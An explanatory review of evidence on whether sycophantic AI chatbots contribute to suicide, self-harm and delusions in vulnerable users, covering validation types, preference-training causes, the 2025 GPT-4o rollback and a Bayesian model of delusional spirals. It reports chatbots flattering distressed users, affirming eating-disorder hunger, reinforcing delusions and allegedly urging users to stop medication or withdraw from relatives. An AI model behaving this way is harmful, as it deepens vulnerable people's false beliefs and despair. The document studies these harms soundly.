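# Excessive AI validation and self-destructive behaviour in vulnerable users: what the evidence shows

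## Validation, vulnerability and self-destructive behaviour

Nearly a quarter of US adults use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for mental health support, according to surveys cited in *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026). These chatbots tend to be sycophantic, which means they agree with, flatter or affirm a user more than the facts or the user's own interests warrant. Clinicians, researchers and bereaved families have reported suicides, self-harm and delusions after long sycophantic conversations. It is not yet known how much the chatbots' agreement contributed to those outcomes.

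### Three things a reply can validate

The word "validation" covers several different acts. Suppose a user writes that their family would be better off without them. A chatbot might reply that feeling like a burden is painful, and that the feeling makes sense after the months the user has described. The chatbot is offering emotional validation, which means treating the feeling as real and understandable without taking a position on whether the family would be better off.

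A different reply might agree that the relatives seem worn down and would probably find life easier without the user. This is belief validation, because it endorses a claim about the world, in this case one that depression tends to produce. A reply that called a plan to die brave or considerate would be action validation, because it approves of something the person intends to do. All of these replies could use the same gentle tone. A careful human helper would usually acknowledge the pain, question the conclusion, and ask whether the user is safe and who could be with them.

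Chi and colleagues tested whether chatbot replies that comfort users also tend to agree with them. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answer 2,991 Reddit posts from venting and advice forums in three ways, with no special instructions, as a close friend and as a therapist. Two language models from other companies then scored the replies for soothing, for reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and for endorsing (agreeing with the user about causes and blame). Each soothing behaviour appeared in 80 to 93% of replies, and each endorsing behaviour in 19 to 40%. The correlation between soothing and endorsing was close to zero, so a reply's warmth barely predicted whether it agreed with the user's account. Both personas soothed more than the default did. The friend persona endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist persona did the reverse. The study shows that a chatbot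 can comfort people without taking their side, but it covers only first replies, not the long conversations that worry clinicians most.

It is harder to separate validating a feeling from endorsing a belief or an act in single messages. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, has separate codes for emotional validation and for agreement with beliefs. But its coding instructions count a reply that agrees a partner's "priorities are elsewhere" as emotional validation, and such a reply also endorses a belief about an absent person. Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, distinguish validating a user's violent feelings from endorsing the violent act, and also code replies that validate self-harm feelings. When they checked their automatic coder against human raters on twenty messages, it found only five of the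 ten that the humans had marked as validating self-harm feelings. Figures for how often chatbots "validate" therefore depend a good deal on how each study codes validation.

### Why therapists pair validation with challenge

Psychotherapists validate patients deliberately and often. In its guidance on treating personality disorder, NHS Scotland recommends validation in almost every interaction with patients, and adds that it "does not necessarily imply approval". It also advises therapists to help patients separate an experience from the reasons given for it, the conclusions drawn from it and the actions that follow.

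Its worked example concerns a man named Bill, whose friend failed to phone as promised. Bill concluded that the friend no longer liked him, and hurt himself to reduce his anger. The therapist fully accepts the feeling, telling Bill that anyone would feel angry and let down if they thought a friend had snubbed them. She questions the belief by asking how he knew the friend had done it on purpose, and Bill comes up with other explanations. She also questions the self-harm, saying she can see why he did it, since nothing else had worked in the past, but asking whether he could have tried the skills he had been learning.

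This pairing is the core of dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which the American psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for people with chronic suicidal behaviour. *The who and what of validation* calls DBT the gold-standard treatment for such behaviour and for borderline personality disorder, a condition of unstable emotions and relationships. Linehan combined the two approaches after each had failed alone. According to *First do no harm*, early attempts in the 1970s used behavioural techniques aimed at change, which clients found invalidating. Many left therapy, and some attempted suicide. In a PsychWire video, Linehan describes switching to kindness, acceptance and listening, and a client then asking, "you're not gonna help me?" *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* reports that patients complained that pure acceptance left their problems and behaviour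 unchanged.

Linehan's critics feared that telling a patient that suicidal thoughts make sense, given everything the patient has been through, would reinforce the thoughts, according to the Carlat Report's *Wounded Healers*. DBT therapists address this concern by being exact about what they are validating. Swales and Heard write that self-harm may be valid as a means to short-term relief, and that the therapist works with the client to separate the valid aspects of the behaviour from the invalid ones. Validation has less scientific support than its standing suggests, since *The who and what of validation* notes that few experiments have examined how or why it works.

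### When validation becomes excessive

Validation becomes excessive when a chatbot endorses a belief or an action that a careful human helper would question or redirect, or when it keeps offering emotional validation without ever challenging the user. Linehan's client objected to roughly the second of these. In an opinion article, *Fatal deception*, Bélisle-Pipon (2026) argues that validation without challenge risks colluding with the patient's illness.

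A reply can cross this line without containing a false statement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the reply shifts toward that cue, and the shift reduces independent judgement or needed correction. A chatbot reply that answers the message about the family only with sympathy, without challenging the sentence, could meet all three. Bluntly contradicting the user does not solve the problem. The NHS Scotland guidance lists hasty reassurance and a premature focus on the positive among the responses that patients find most invalidating.

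Whether validation is harmful also depends on the person. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots. A language model played users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment who were trying, for example, to get a belief confirmed or get help with a risky act. Another model scored the chatbots' replies for concerning behaviour. Scores were highest with simulated users in psychosis or mania and lower with simulated healthy users, and they rose as conversations went on. Risk was highest when a reply that would ordinarily be supportive reinforced the mechanism of the user's particular illness.

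The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so the scores measure what chatbots can produce under pressure, not how often real users get such replies or what happens to those who do. Twenty-seven clinicians also rated exchanges for concerning behaviour, and their ratings correlated with one another at only 0.41. Professionals agree much more about extreme cases than about those in between.

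### Why measures of sycophancy disagree

Researchers have the same trouble with sycophancy as a whole. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours they measured by whether the chatbot defers to the user's position (a factual claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person (their traits or emotions). It also separated explicit deference, such as open agreement or praise, from implicit deference through tone, framing and omission. The table shows how many papers cover each kind; a paper can count under several.

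| | Factual claims | Opinions and interpretations | Traits and abilities | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Most of this research tests whether a model will give up a correct answer when the user objects. This is easy to score, but it is quite different from a conversation about wanting to die. The reply that comforts the user without addressing the claim about the family belongs in the implicit row of the table, where there are few studies.

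Two widely used tests of sycophancy rank Google's Gemini at opposite ends. SycEval, which measures whether a model yields to factual rebuttals, ranks it as the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and acceptance of a user's framing in personal advice, ranks it as the least. Ye and colleagues point out that both tests may be right, because they measure different behaviours. Other studies use different definitions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), for example, defines sycophancy as active affirmation of a user's views and compares it with a neutral chatbot. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) objects that none of the measures it reviewed assessed how people perceive the replies. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues have since tried to fill that gap in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026).

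Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts differed widely, however, over which behaviours count. On a scale from −3 to +3, they gave unwarranted praise an average of 1.74. Implicit deference to the user as a person, such as softened feedback, averaged 0.14, which is close to neutral. Many specialists would therefore not apply the term to much of what an over-accommodating chatbot might say to a distressed user. Findings on whether sycophancy harms people are hard to interpret without knowing which behaviour the researchers tested.

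### Why chatbots validate

The usual explanation for sycophancy is the way models are trained. After a model has learned from a large body of text and examples of good answers, developers apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds more likely. Part of the score commonly reflects what people like, and people often like agreement. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of experts agreed that this sort of preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy, and 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic replies.

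Chi and colleagues also found that ordinary raters, judging by majority vote, noticed only 60% of the endorsements that clinically trained raters had agreed on, and rated the friend and therapist replies as similarly helpful. Raters cannot mark down an endorsement they do not notice, so training on their ratings would do little to remove it.

The best-known example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the company began releasing the update on 24 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It says the update aimed to please users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that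 celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

OpenAI traced the change to several adjustments that had each looked harmless, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in routine tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

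The withdrawn version was in use for less than a week, so it can account for only a small part of the reported harms. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about emotional attachment to it, began to increase soon after GPT-4o was released in May 2024, long before the withdrawn version.

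Newer models do better on the worst failures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards, though OpenAI both set those standards and measured the results. In the simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues, newer versions generally behaved less worryingly than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. All nine chatbots in those simulations date from 2025 or earlier.

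Milder agreement has been more persistent. Ye and colleagues note that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT's advice questions, although OpenAI had trained it to be less so, and Chi and colleagues measured their endorsement rates on GPT-5.6, a 2026 model. Vladimir Gubailovsky's Russian news report, *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More*, describes a Stanford study in which nearly half of the documented weaknesses of language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, while the tendency to agree with users had increased. Most likely, developers have trained away much of the flagrant encouragement of danger but much less of the everyday tendency to take the user's side.

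### Vulnerable users, self-destructive behaviour and delusions

A vulnerable user is someone whose condition or circumstances raise their risk of harm. Mental illness, suicidal thoughts, youth, isolation and loss of sleep can all raise this risk, and some can develop quickly enough to make a person vulnerable within a week. Vulnerable users may also have the most to gain from a kind reply. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that users facing trauma, mental illness or isolation often seek out affirming answers. The researchers describe the chatbot's agreeableness as both "risk and resource".

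Self-destructive behaviour means suicide, suicide attempts, self-harm and other conduct that damages a person's health or life, such as extreme food restriction or stopping needed medication. It does not include delusions, which are firmly held false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. Delusions that begin or worsen alongside chatbot use are called AI-associated delusions, a term that does not imply a cause, or "AI psychosis" in the press. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) use "AI-associated delusions" more narrowly, for false beliefs that a person and a chatbot build up together over sustained interaction, and they offer a hypothesis about how this happens. They also distinguish cases in which a chatbot worsens an existing illness from cases in which new symptoms appear in a previously healthy person.

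Delusions are relevant because they can lead to self-harm or to abandoning treatment. In some of the cases that Augustin and colleagues review, chatbots allegedly advised users to stop their medication. Delusions are also the best-studied of the reported harms. But many people with delusions never harm themselves, and many people who die by suicide have no delusions, so evidence that chatbots can strengthen a delusion is at most indirect evidence about suicide. Similarly, of seven lawsuits against OpenAI that Bélisle-Pipon summarises, all filed in California in late 2025, four concern deaths by suicide and three concern psychosis or delusional episodes that the person survived. No court had ruled on these allegations when he wrote.

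### Cause and coincidence

Two things are associated if they occur together more often than expected by chance, for example if heavy chatbot users report more suicidal thoughts than light users. One causes the other only if changing the first would change the second. A causal claim about a particular person therefore depends on what would have happened to that person without the chatbot, or with a less validating one. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers estimate it by comparing groups.

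Such comparisons are prone to confounding and reverse causation. A confounder is a third factor that raises both chatbot use and harm. Worsening depression, for instance, can keep someone up at night typing to a chatbot and also make self-harm more likely. In reverse causation, the crisis led to the chatbot use, and the order of events can be hard to establish afterwards. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the less obvious harms of chatbot use, and notes that they may come before a marked breakdown. In any one patient, they might equally be early signs of an illness that led the person to use the chatbot.

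Selection bias arises when the cases studied are not typical of all users. Lawsuits and news stories cover the worst outcomes and leave out the conversations that ended well or had no effect. This matters because suicidal thoughts are common with or without chatbots. Platformer cites data showing that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

People who accept most of these facts draw three different conclusions. Some think excessive validation helps cause the harm by strengthening beliefs and plans that a more challenging reply would have weakened. Others think the reports mostly reflect who uses chatbots and who gets counted, since people already in crisis seek chatbots out and the worst cases attract attention. A third group thinks supportive chatbots help more distressed people than they harm, so making them colder could do more damage than it prevents.

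## The view that excessive validation helps cause the harm

In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in an editorial that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. His evidence then was little more than his own experiments with ChatGPT. Users and especially their relatives have since written to him describing such cases, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He told the university he was "quite certain that there is a causal relationship", but called his opinion "quite uninteresting" and said the hypothesis needed testing.

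Østergaard thinks sycophancy is the likely cause of the harm. In *Chatbots and delusions* (2025), he describes a user prone to psychosis who mentions a slightly odd or improbable idea. The chatbot confirms it, and after many such exchanges the user's thoughts may "spiral out of control (and reality)".

Hamilton Morrin and Tom Pollak, psychiatrists at King's College London, reached a similar explanation from reported cases. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Morrin calls the effect "a sort of echo chamber for one" and says the feedback might "deepen and sustain delusions in a way we have not seen before". Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call the process "bidirectional belief amplification", because the user's beliefs and the chatbot's replies strengthen each other. They argue that in extreme cases this can "precipitate and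 maintain symptoms of psychiatric illness". Two of them report similar dynamics among their own patients in UK clinics. Three of the nine researchers work for Microsoft AI or Google DeepMind, so some people in the AI industry share this view.

Folie à deux is a rare condition in which two people come to share a delusion. Pollak notes that in classic cases the two are close and one has some power over the other. He suspects that a chatbot's apparent omniscience can create a similar imbalance. Augustin and colleagues, including Pollak and Morrin, treat the comparison with chatbots as a metaphor because a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on.

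### Starting, precipitating and worsening an illness

The claim that validation causes delusions can mean three things. It can mean that a chatbot started an illness in someone who had no particular vulnerability and would otherwise have stayed well. It can mean that the chatbot precipitated an episode in someone already at risk, and that the episode would otherwise have come later or not at all. Or it can mean that the chatbot worsened or prolonged the illness of someone who would have been ill anyway.

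Worsening is the least disputed of these among people who hold this view. In his 2025 editorial, Østergaard includes both precipitating and worsening when he writes that chatbots may "trigger and/or maintain" delusional thinking in people prone to psychosis. By August 2026 he had also accepted that a chatbot could help cause a severe episode in someone with no known history of mental illness. Dohnány and colleagues expect the greatest risk among people with existing vulnerabilities, and subtler effects in everyone else.

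The claim that chatbots can make a well person ill is much more contested. In *Delusions by design?* (2025), Morrin, Pollak and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether chatbots could cause psychosis in people without an existing vulnerability. Kumari and Otermans (2026), in *Chatbot psychosis*, are more confident that long conversations can bring on new delusions, though they think loneliness, low self-esteem and stress very likely make some users more susceptible.

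Pollak set out the case for a new kind of illness in The Thinking Mind Podcast's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026). Most of the people in the cases reported from spring 2025 onwards had no psychiatric history, which surprised his group so much that they doubted it. The people affected were typically in their mid-thirties or older, whereas schizophrenia usually begins in the late teens or early twenties. Most had grandiose delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that usually accompany psychosis. One or two came to doubt their delusions after a second chatbot told them the ideas made no sense. Pollak says he would not expect that if an illness had simply been developing on its own.

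These observations come largely from media accounts and self-reports, so the age pattern may partly reflect who comes forward. One or two recoveries are also weak evidence, because brief psychotic episodes sometimes end without any intervention. Pollak himself expects the cases to be a mixture, and says emergency departments are not overflowing with such patients. Augustin and colleagues state that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

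Clinicians may never be able to tell whether AI validation started an individual patient's illness or precipitated one to which the patient was already vulnerable. Vulnerability to psychosis often becomes apparent only at the first episode, so a patient with no psychiatric history may still have been vulnerable.

### How the loop would work

The loop begins when a user voices a belief, often after weeks of ordinary use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, describe people who start by using a chatbot for work or study, find it helpful, and move on to personal or philosophical subjects. Pollak points out that even in early 2025, a chatbot would almost certainly have disagreed with a user who claimed to have special powers. But it has no reason to object when a user says they feel great today and have more energy than usual. Small steps like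 this can add up to what Pollak's group calls epistemic drift, in which the user slowly moves away from shared reality without noticing.

Next, the chatbot affirms the belief and adds to it. Pollak, who thinks people underestimate the second part, says "it reflects back, and then it adds, it elaborates". In at least two-thirds of the cases his group has seen, much of the delusional content seems to have appeared first in the chatbot's messages. Augustin and colleagues propose that three tendencies combine: the chatbot copies the user's style of language, builds new content from the user's history and ideas, and agrees instead of testing the result against reality. There is separate evidence for each tendency, but the combined effect is still a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a chatbot that agreed less but kept elaborating could still do harm.

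On this view, excessive validation makes users more confident in their beliefs. Augustin and colleagues cite experiments by Glickman and Sharot in which people who worked repeatedly with a biased AI system became more biased, and the effect was larger than when they worked with other people. Those systems were not chatbots, and the judgements concerned things like perception and emotion. Controlled trials have since tested how sycophantic chatbots affect ordinary opinions, but the effect on patients is still an inference. Dohnány and colleagues give a reason to expect a larger effect in people with psychosis, who tend to form firm beliefs on little evidence.

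As users grow more confident, they consult other people less. Pollak says that now "your community might be you and Claude", in which case nobody else can say that a belief is strange. Dohnány and colleagues add that a chatbot carries no risk of rejection, which may draw socially anxious people away from friends who would disagree with them. They cite two studies, from OpenAI and MIT, that linked heavy use with loneliness and isolation, but this could also be because lonely people use chatbots more.

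Finally, the user's next message is more extreme, and the chatbot responds to that. Dohnány and colleagues tested this by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch, while another copy played the chatbot. The simulated workers varied in initial paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, more paranoia in one speaker's message predicted more in the other's next message, with a coefficient of 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot.

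The second figure is useful evidence about chatbots, since it shows a model adapting to paranoia. The first is about a language model playing a person, and language models readily adapt to whatever they are told. Augustin and colleagues cite some evidence from real users, an analysis of 1,319 GPT-4o conversations. The chatbot adjusted its language mostly at the first message, while users gradually adopted more of the chatbot's wording, which doesn't show that they adopted its claims.

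Østergaard suspects that chatbots affect mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, somewhat differently. He thinks they mainly intensify the mood by matching the user's excitement, keeping pace with racing thoughts, encouraging sexual impulses and being available all night. When he posed as a user in a mildly manic state, ChatGPT praised his energy, helped him draft a flirtatious message to a waitress, and wrote a pitch for an astrology-based cryptocurrency. He acknowledges that this was a single conversation, held to prove a point. If he is right, emotional validation and action validation could both do harm without the user forming a new false belief.

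### A Bayesian model of the loop

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user who reasons perfectly to test whether only careless or already deluded people can be drawn into such a spiral. The simulated user is a Bayesian reasoner, who assigns a probability to a belief and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence arrives.

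The simulated user starts with 50% confidence in each of two answers to a question, one true and one false. In each round, the user voices one of the answers, with a probability equal to their confidence in it. The chatbot then privately draws two relevant facts, each of which has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise points away from it. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the answer the user has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100%. At first, they had the user assume that every reply was impartial.

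Suppose the user wonders whether their colleagues are plotting against them, which they are not. The user voices the suspicion, and the chatbot replies with a fact that supports it. Such a fact has a 0.6 probability if there is a plot and 0.4 if there is not, so the user's new confidence in the plot is:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

A second supporting reply raises the user's confidence in the false answer from 60% to 69%. Each supporting reply multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the user's confidence passes 99% once supporting replies outnumber opposing ones by twelve. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user becomes at least 99% confident of the false answer within 100 rounds.

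The user does the arithmetic correctly but mistakenly treats the replies as a fair sample of the facts. An impartial chatbot would support the false suspicion 40% of the time whatever the user said, so over a long conversation the user would normally learn the truth. A completely sycophantic chatbot supports the suspicion as often as the user voices it, which is 50% of the time at the start, 60% after one supporting reply and 69% after two. Each supporting reply strengthens the belief and so makes further support more likely, even though the chatbot isn't trying to persuade the user of anything.

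*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a chatbot that offers examples chosen to fit the user's hypothesis. The user becomes steadily more certain of the hypothesis without getting closer to the truth.

### Whether accurate replies or warnings would prevent it

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. They also tested two possible remedies, limiting the chatbot to true facts and telling the user that it might be sycophantic. The table compares the rates of catastrophic spirals with the rate for a chatbot that was always impartial.

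| | Chatbot can invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| User assumes it is impartial | Rises from almost zero to 50% as sycophancy increases | Less often, but still above the impartial chatbot even at 10% sycophancy |
| User knows it may be sycophantic | Much less often; above the impartial chatbot at 10 to 50% sycophancy, and declining from 60% | Less often than for the trusting user; above the impartial chatbot from 20% sycophancy upwards |

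Accuracy helps less than one might expect because the chatbot can still choose which truth to report. If it has two facts to choose from, there is a 64% chance that at least one supports the user's false suspicion, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. For a trusting user, agreement also did more damage than inaccuracy alone. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's views, produced fewer spirals at every level than one that agreed with the user.

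A warned user has to judge from the same replies both what is true and how far to trust the chatbot. Constant agreement is easy to spot, so the user soon stops taking the replies seriously. Moderate sycophancy is harder to detect because the chatbot is sometimes informative. Selective truths are also harder to detect than inventions, and among warned users the chatbot that selected truths caused more spirals than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues point to two men in press reports, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept spiralling.

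### What the model can and cannot show

Chandra and colleagues changed the level of sycophancy in a simulation and held everything else constant, so sycophancy caused the false certainty in their simulated users. Whether it does so in real people depends on how closely they resemble those users.

The simulated user differs from real people in at least two important ways. It gets information only from the chatbot, whereas most people also have friends, relatives and the news. It also starts undecided. Someone who initially gave a plot a one in a thousand chance of being real would need 29 more supporting replies than opposing ones to become 99% sure, and almost all of their early messages would express the ordinary view, which a sycophantic chatbot would confirm. The model therefore explains how a suspicion grows much better than how it begins, and it supports the claims about precipitating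 and worsening illness more than the claim about starting it. Pollak observes that chatbots often introduce delusional content themselves, which could explain how a suspicion begins, but the model does not include this.

The model also produces spirals far too often to serve as a forecast. If 60% of replies are sycophantic, roughly a third of the model's trusting, undecided users become nearly certain of something false. Chandra and colleagues cite SycEval's figures of 50 to 70% as a rough guide to real chatbots, although that test covers only factual rebuttals. Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude in which fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality. Most of those conversations were probably not about doubtful beliefs, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest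 that most people have protections that the model leaves out.

Other reasonable assumptions give the opposite result. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models two users who disagree and consult a chatbot that has real information but slants it towards each user's leaning. The gap between their views changes by w × [2(β − b) − g], where g is the original gap, β is the chatbot's actual slant, b is the slant the users expect, and w is the weight they give its advice. If they expect the actual slant, the first term is zero and the advice brings their views closer. It drives them apart only if the unexpected part of the slant is more than half the original gap.

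Chandra and colleagues reply that an ideal reasoner marks the upper limit of how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, so it should be no surprise if ordinary people are vulnerable too. This is a good answer to anyone who blames users' carelessness, but a less convincing argument that spirals are common, because real people can also resist in ways that have little to do with reasoning, such as losing interest, going to sleep or telling a relative about the idea. The researchers also say that they chose the model's numbers arbitrarily and that the general pattern does not depend on them. If the model is right, people should become more certain of false beliefs when a chatbot agrees with them more, even if everything it tells them is true, and experiments can test this.

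### From delusions to suicide

Almost all of this work is about delusions. Olisaeloka and colleagues write that severe AI-associated delusions can end in acute crises, including self-harm or suicide risk. For excessive validation to contribute to harm in suicidal people without delusions, the AI would have to validate something else, such as hopelessness, the feeling of being a burden, secrecy or a suicide plan.

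Hopelessness and the feeling of being a burden are the closest to the beliefs in the Bayesian model. A user who says their family would be better off without them can cite many true facts, such as money worries or an exhausted partner. A chatbot could repeat those facts sympathetically and leave out how much the family would grieve. The same kind of selective truth misled the simulated users. The closest human evidence that Chandra and colleagues mention is on co-rumination, in which adolescent friends repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed. This makes it plausible that a chatbot could deepen despair, but the evidence is about anxiety and depression rather than suicide, and about friends who are also struggling rather than chatbots.

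The model fits despair less well in other respects. A person might act on the belief that they are a burden while much less than 99% sure of it, and a crisis may develop in one night rather than over a hundred exchanges. Hopelessness also depends heavily on mood, and no single fact about the present can settle whether life will improve.

If a chatbot approves of a user's decision to hide suicidal thoughts from their family, the family has no chance to challenge those thoughts or help keep the person safe. Augustin and colleagues cite allegations that chatbots advised people with delusions to see less of their relatives and friends. The evidence that this happens with suicidal users comes from individual transcripts and lawsuits. The claim that this isolation makes a suicide attempt more likely is an inference, though a reasonable one.

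Action validation means approving of a plan. It needs no feedback loop, since a single reply might matter to someone who is undecided and close to acting. Dohnány and colleagues point out that content filters look for openly dangerous material, such as explicit suicidal statements, so safeguards are most likely to work against this kind of validation. They think the filters are relatively insensitive to the slow strengthening of a belief, so weeks of sympathetic agreement that someone is a burden might not trigger them.

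The same mechanism could sometimes protect people. The sycophantic chatbot in the Bayesian model reinforces whichever view the user expresses, and many suicidal people are torn between wanting to die and wanting to live. When they mention a reason to stay alive, a chatbot that tends to agree should reinforce that too. On this theory, the danger is greatest for people who express only despair, and for those whose chatbot reinforces their despair but ignores their reasons to live.

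## The view that the reports mostly reflect who uses chatbots and who is counted

A feedback loop between user and chatbot could be real and still explain few of the reported cases. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, says he expected a wave of new patients when he began reading about "AI psychosis" in the news, but it never came. He is comfortable saying that chatbots very rarely trigger psychosis in people with no history of it.

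In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, the Swedish psychologists Carlbring and Andersson (2025) describe the phenomenon as "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology". Both they and Torous accept that a chatbot which agrees with a delusion can make it worse, but they are unsure how often this happens and whether most of the people in the reports would have become ill anyway.

### People in crisis seek out chatbots

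If many people in crisis use chatbots heavily, many people who harm themselves will leave long chat logs, whether or not the conversations affected them. There is some evidence of heavier use among people at risk of psychosis. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 and screened them for the unusual experiences that can precede psychosis. People with high scores were no more likely than others to have tried an AI chatbot, but among those who had, 22% of high scorers used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of low scorers. High scorers also used them more for emotional support, and their odds of regarding one as a therapist were about three times as high. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the symptoms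 or the heavy use came first.

Very heavy use is also unusual. According to OpenAI figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenagers who use ChatGPT talk to it for more than three hours at a stretch. Such a small group probably differs from other users in many ways besides time spent on ChatGPT.

An invented example shows how large a gap this can create. Suppose ten million people use chatbots, and chatbots have no effect on self-harm. One per cent of the users are in crisis. Of those, 30% use a chatbot heavily and 5% harm themselves within a year. Of the other users, 5% use a chatbot heavily and 0.1% harm themselves within a year.

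| | Number of users | Harm themselves in a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users in crisis | 30,000 | 1,500 | 5% |
| Heavy users not in crisis | 495,000 | 495 | 0.1% |
| **All heavy users** | **525,000** | **1,995** | **0.38%** |
| Other users in crisis | 70,000 | 3,500 | 5% |
| Other users not in crisis | 9,405,000 | 9,405 | 0.1% |
| **All other users** | **9,475,000** | **12,905** | **0.14%** |

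Heavy users harm themselves 2.8 times as often as other users because nearly 6% of them are in crisis, compared with less than 1% of other users. This accounts for the whole difference, and the chatbots had no effect on the heavy users.

If researchers compare only people in crisis, the difference disappears, because 5% of them harm themselves however much they use a chatbot. But this works only if the researchers know who is in crisis. If their questionnaire misses half of these people, heavy users among those it classes as not in crisis would still harm themselves about twice as often as the others, and researchers could easily blame the chatbot for the remaining difference.

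These explanations don't rule out the possibility that a chatbot's replies also harm people in crisis. Hospital patients die more often than other people because they are already ill, but bad treatment can still kill them. Suppose that, in the example, heavy use did raise the yearly rate of self-harm among people in crisis from 5% to 7.5%. Heavy users would then harm themselves 3.8 times as often as others, but that figure alone would not show how much of the difference was due to the chatbot. A higher rate of self-harm among heavy users is therefore weak evidence that chatbots cause it, though it does not count against that possibility.

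### Early illness can cause the heavy use

A developing illness can cause the behaviour that relatives later blame on the chatbot. Mania, for example, brings grandiose ideas and less need for sleep, according to health advice quoted in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Someone in that state might well stay up all night telling a chatbot about a discovery they believe is extraordinary.

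Psychosis often develops gradually too. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, a schizophrenia researcher describes an early stage, the prodrome, in which people have weaker forms of delusions that they don't yet hold with full conviction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode often consult search engines about their delusional perceptions, and that a chatbot can replace the search engine. A chat log that begins with ordinary requests and becomes steadily stranger might come from someone who was already developing psychosis or from a healthy person whom a chatbot had led into a delusion.

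Torous gives the example of someone developing schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. He would expect the illness to continue even if somebody took the chatbot away.

Some clinical records fit this account. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They identified 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, and 17 of these were in their first episode. They judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. The high number of first episodes could mean that early illness leads people to use chatbots. Bergson and colleagues suggest instead that people in the early phase may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot's influence,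 but the records fit both explanations.

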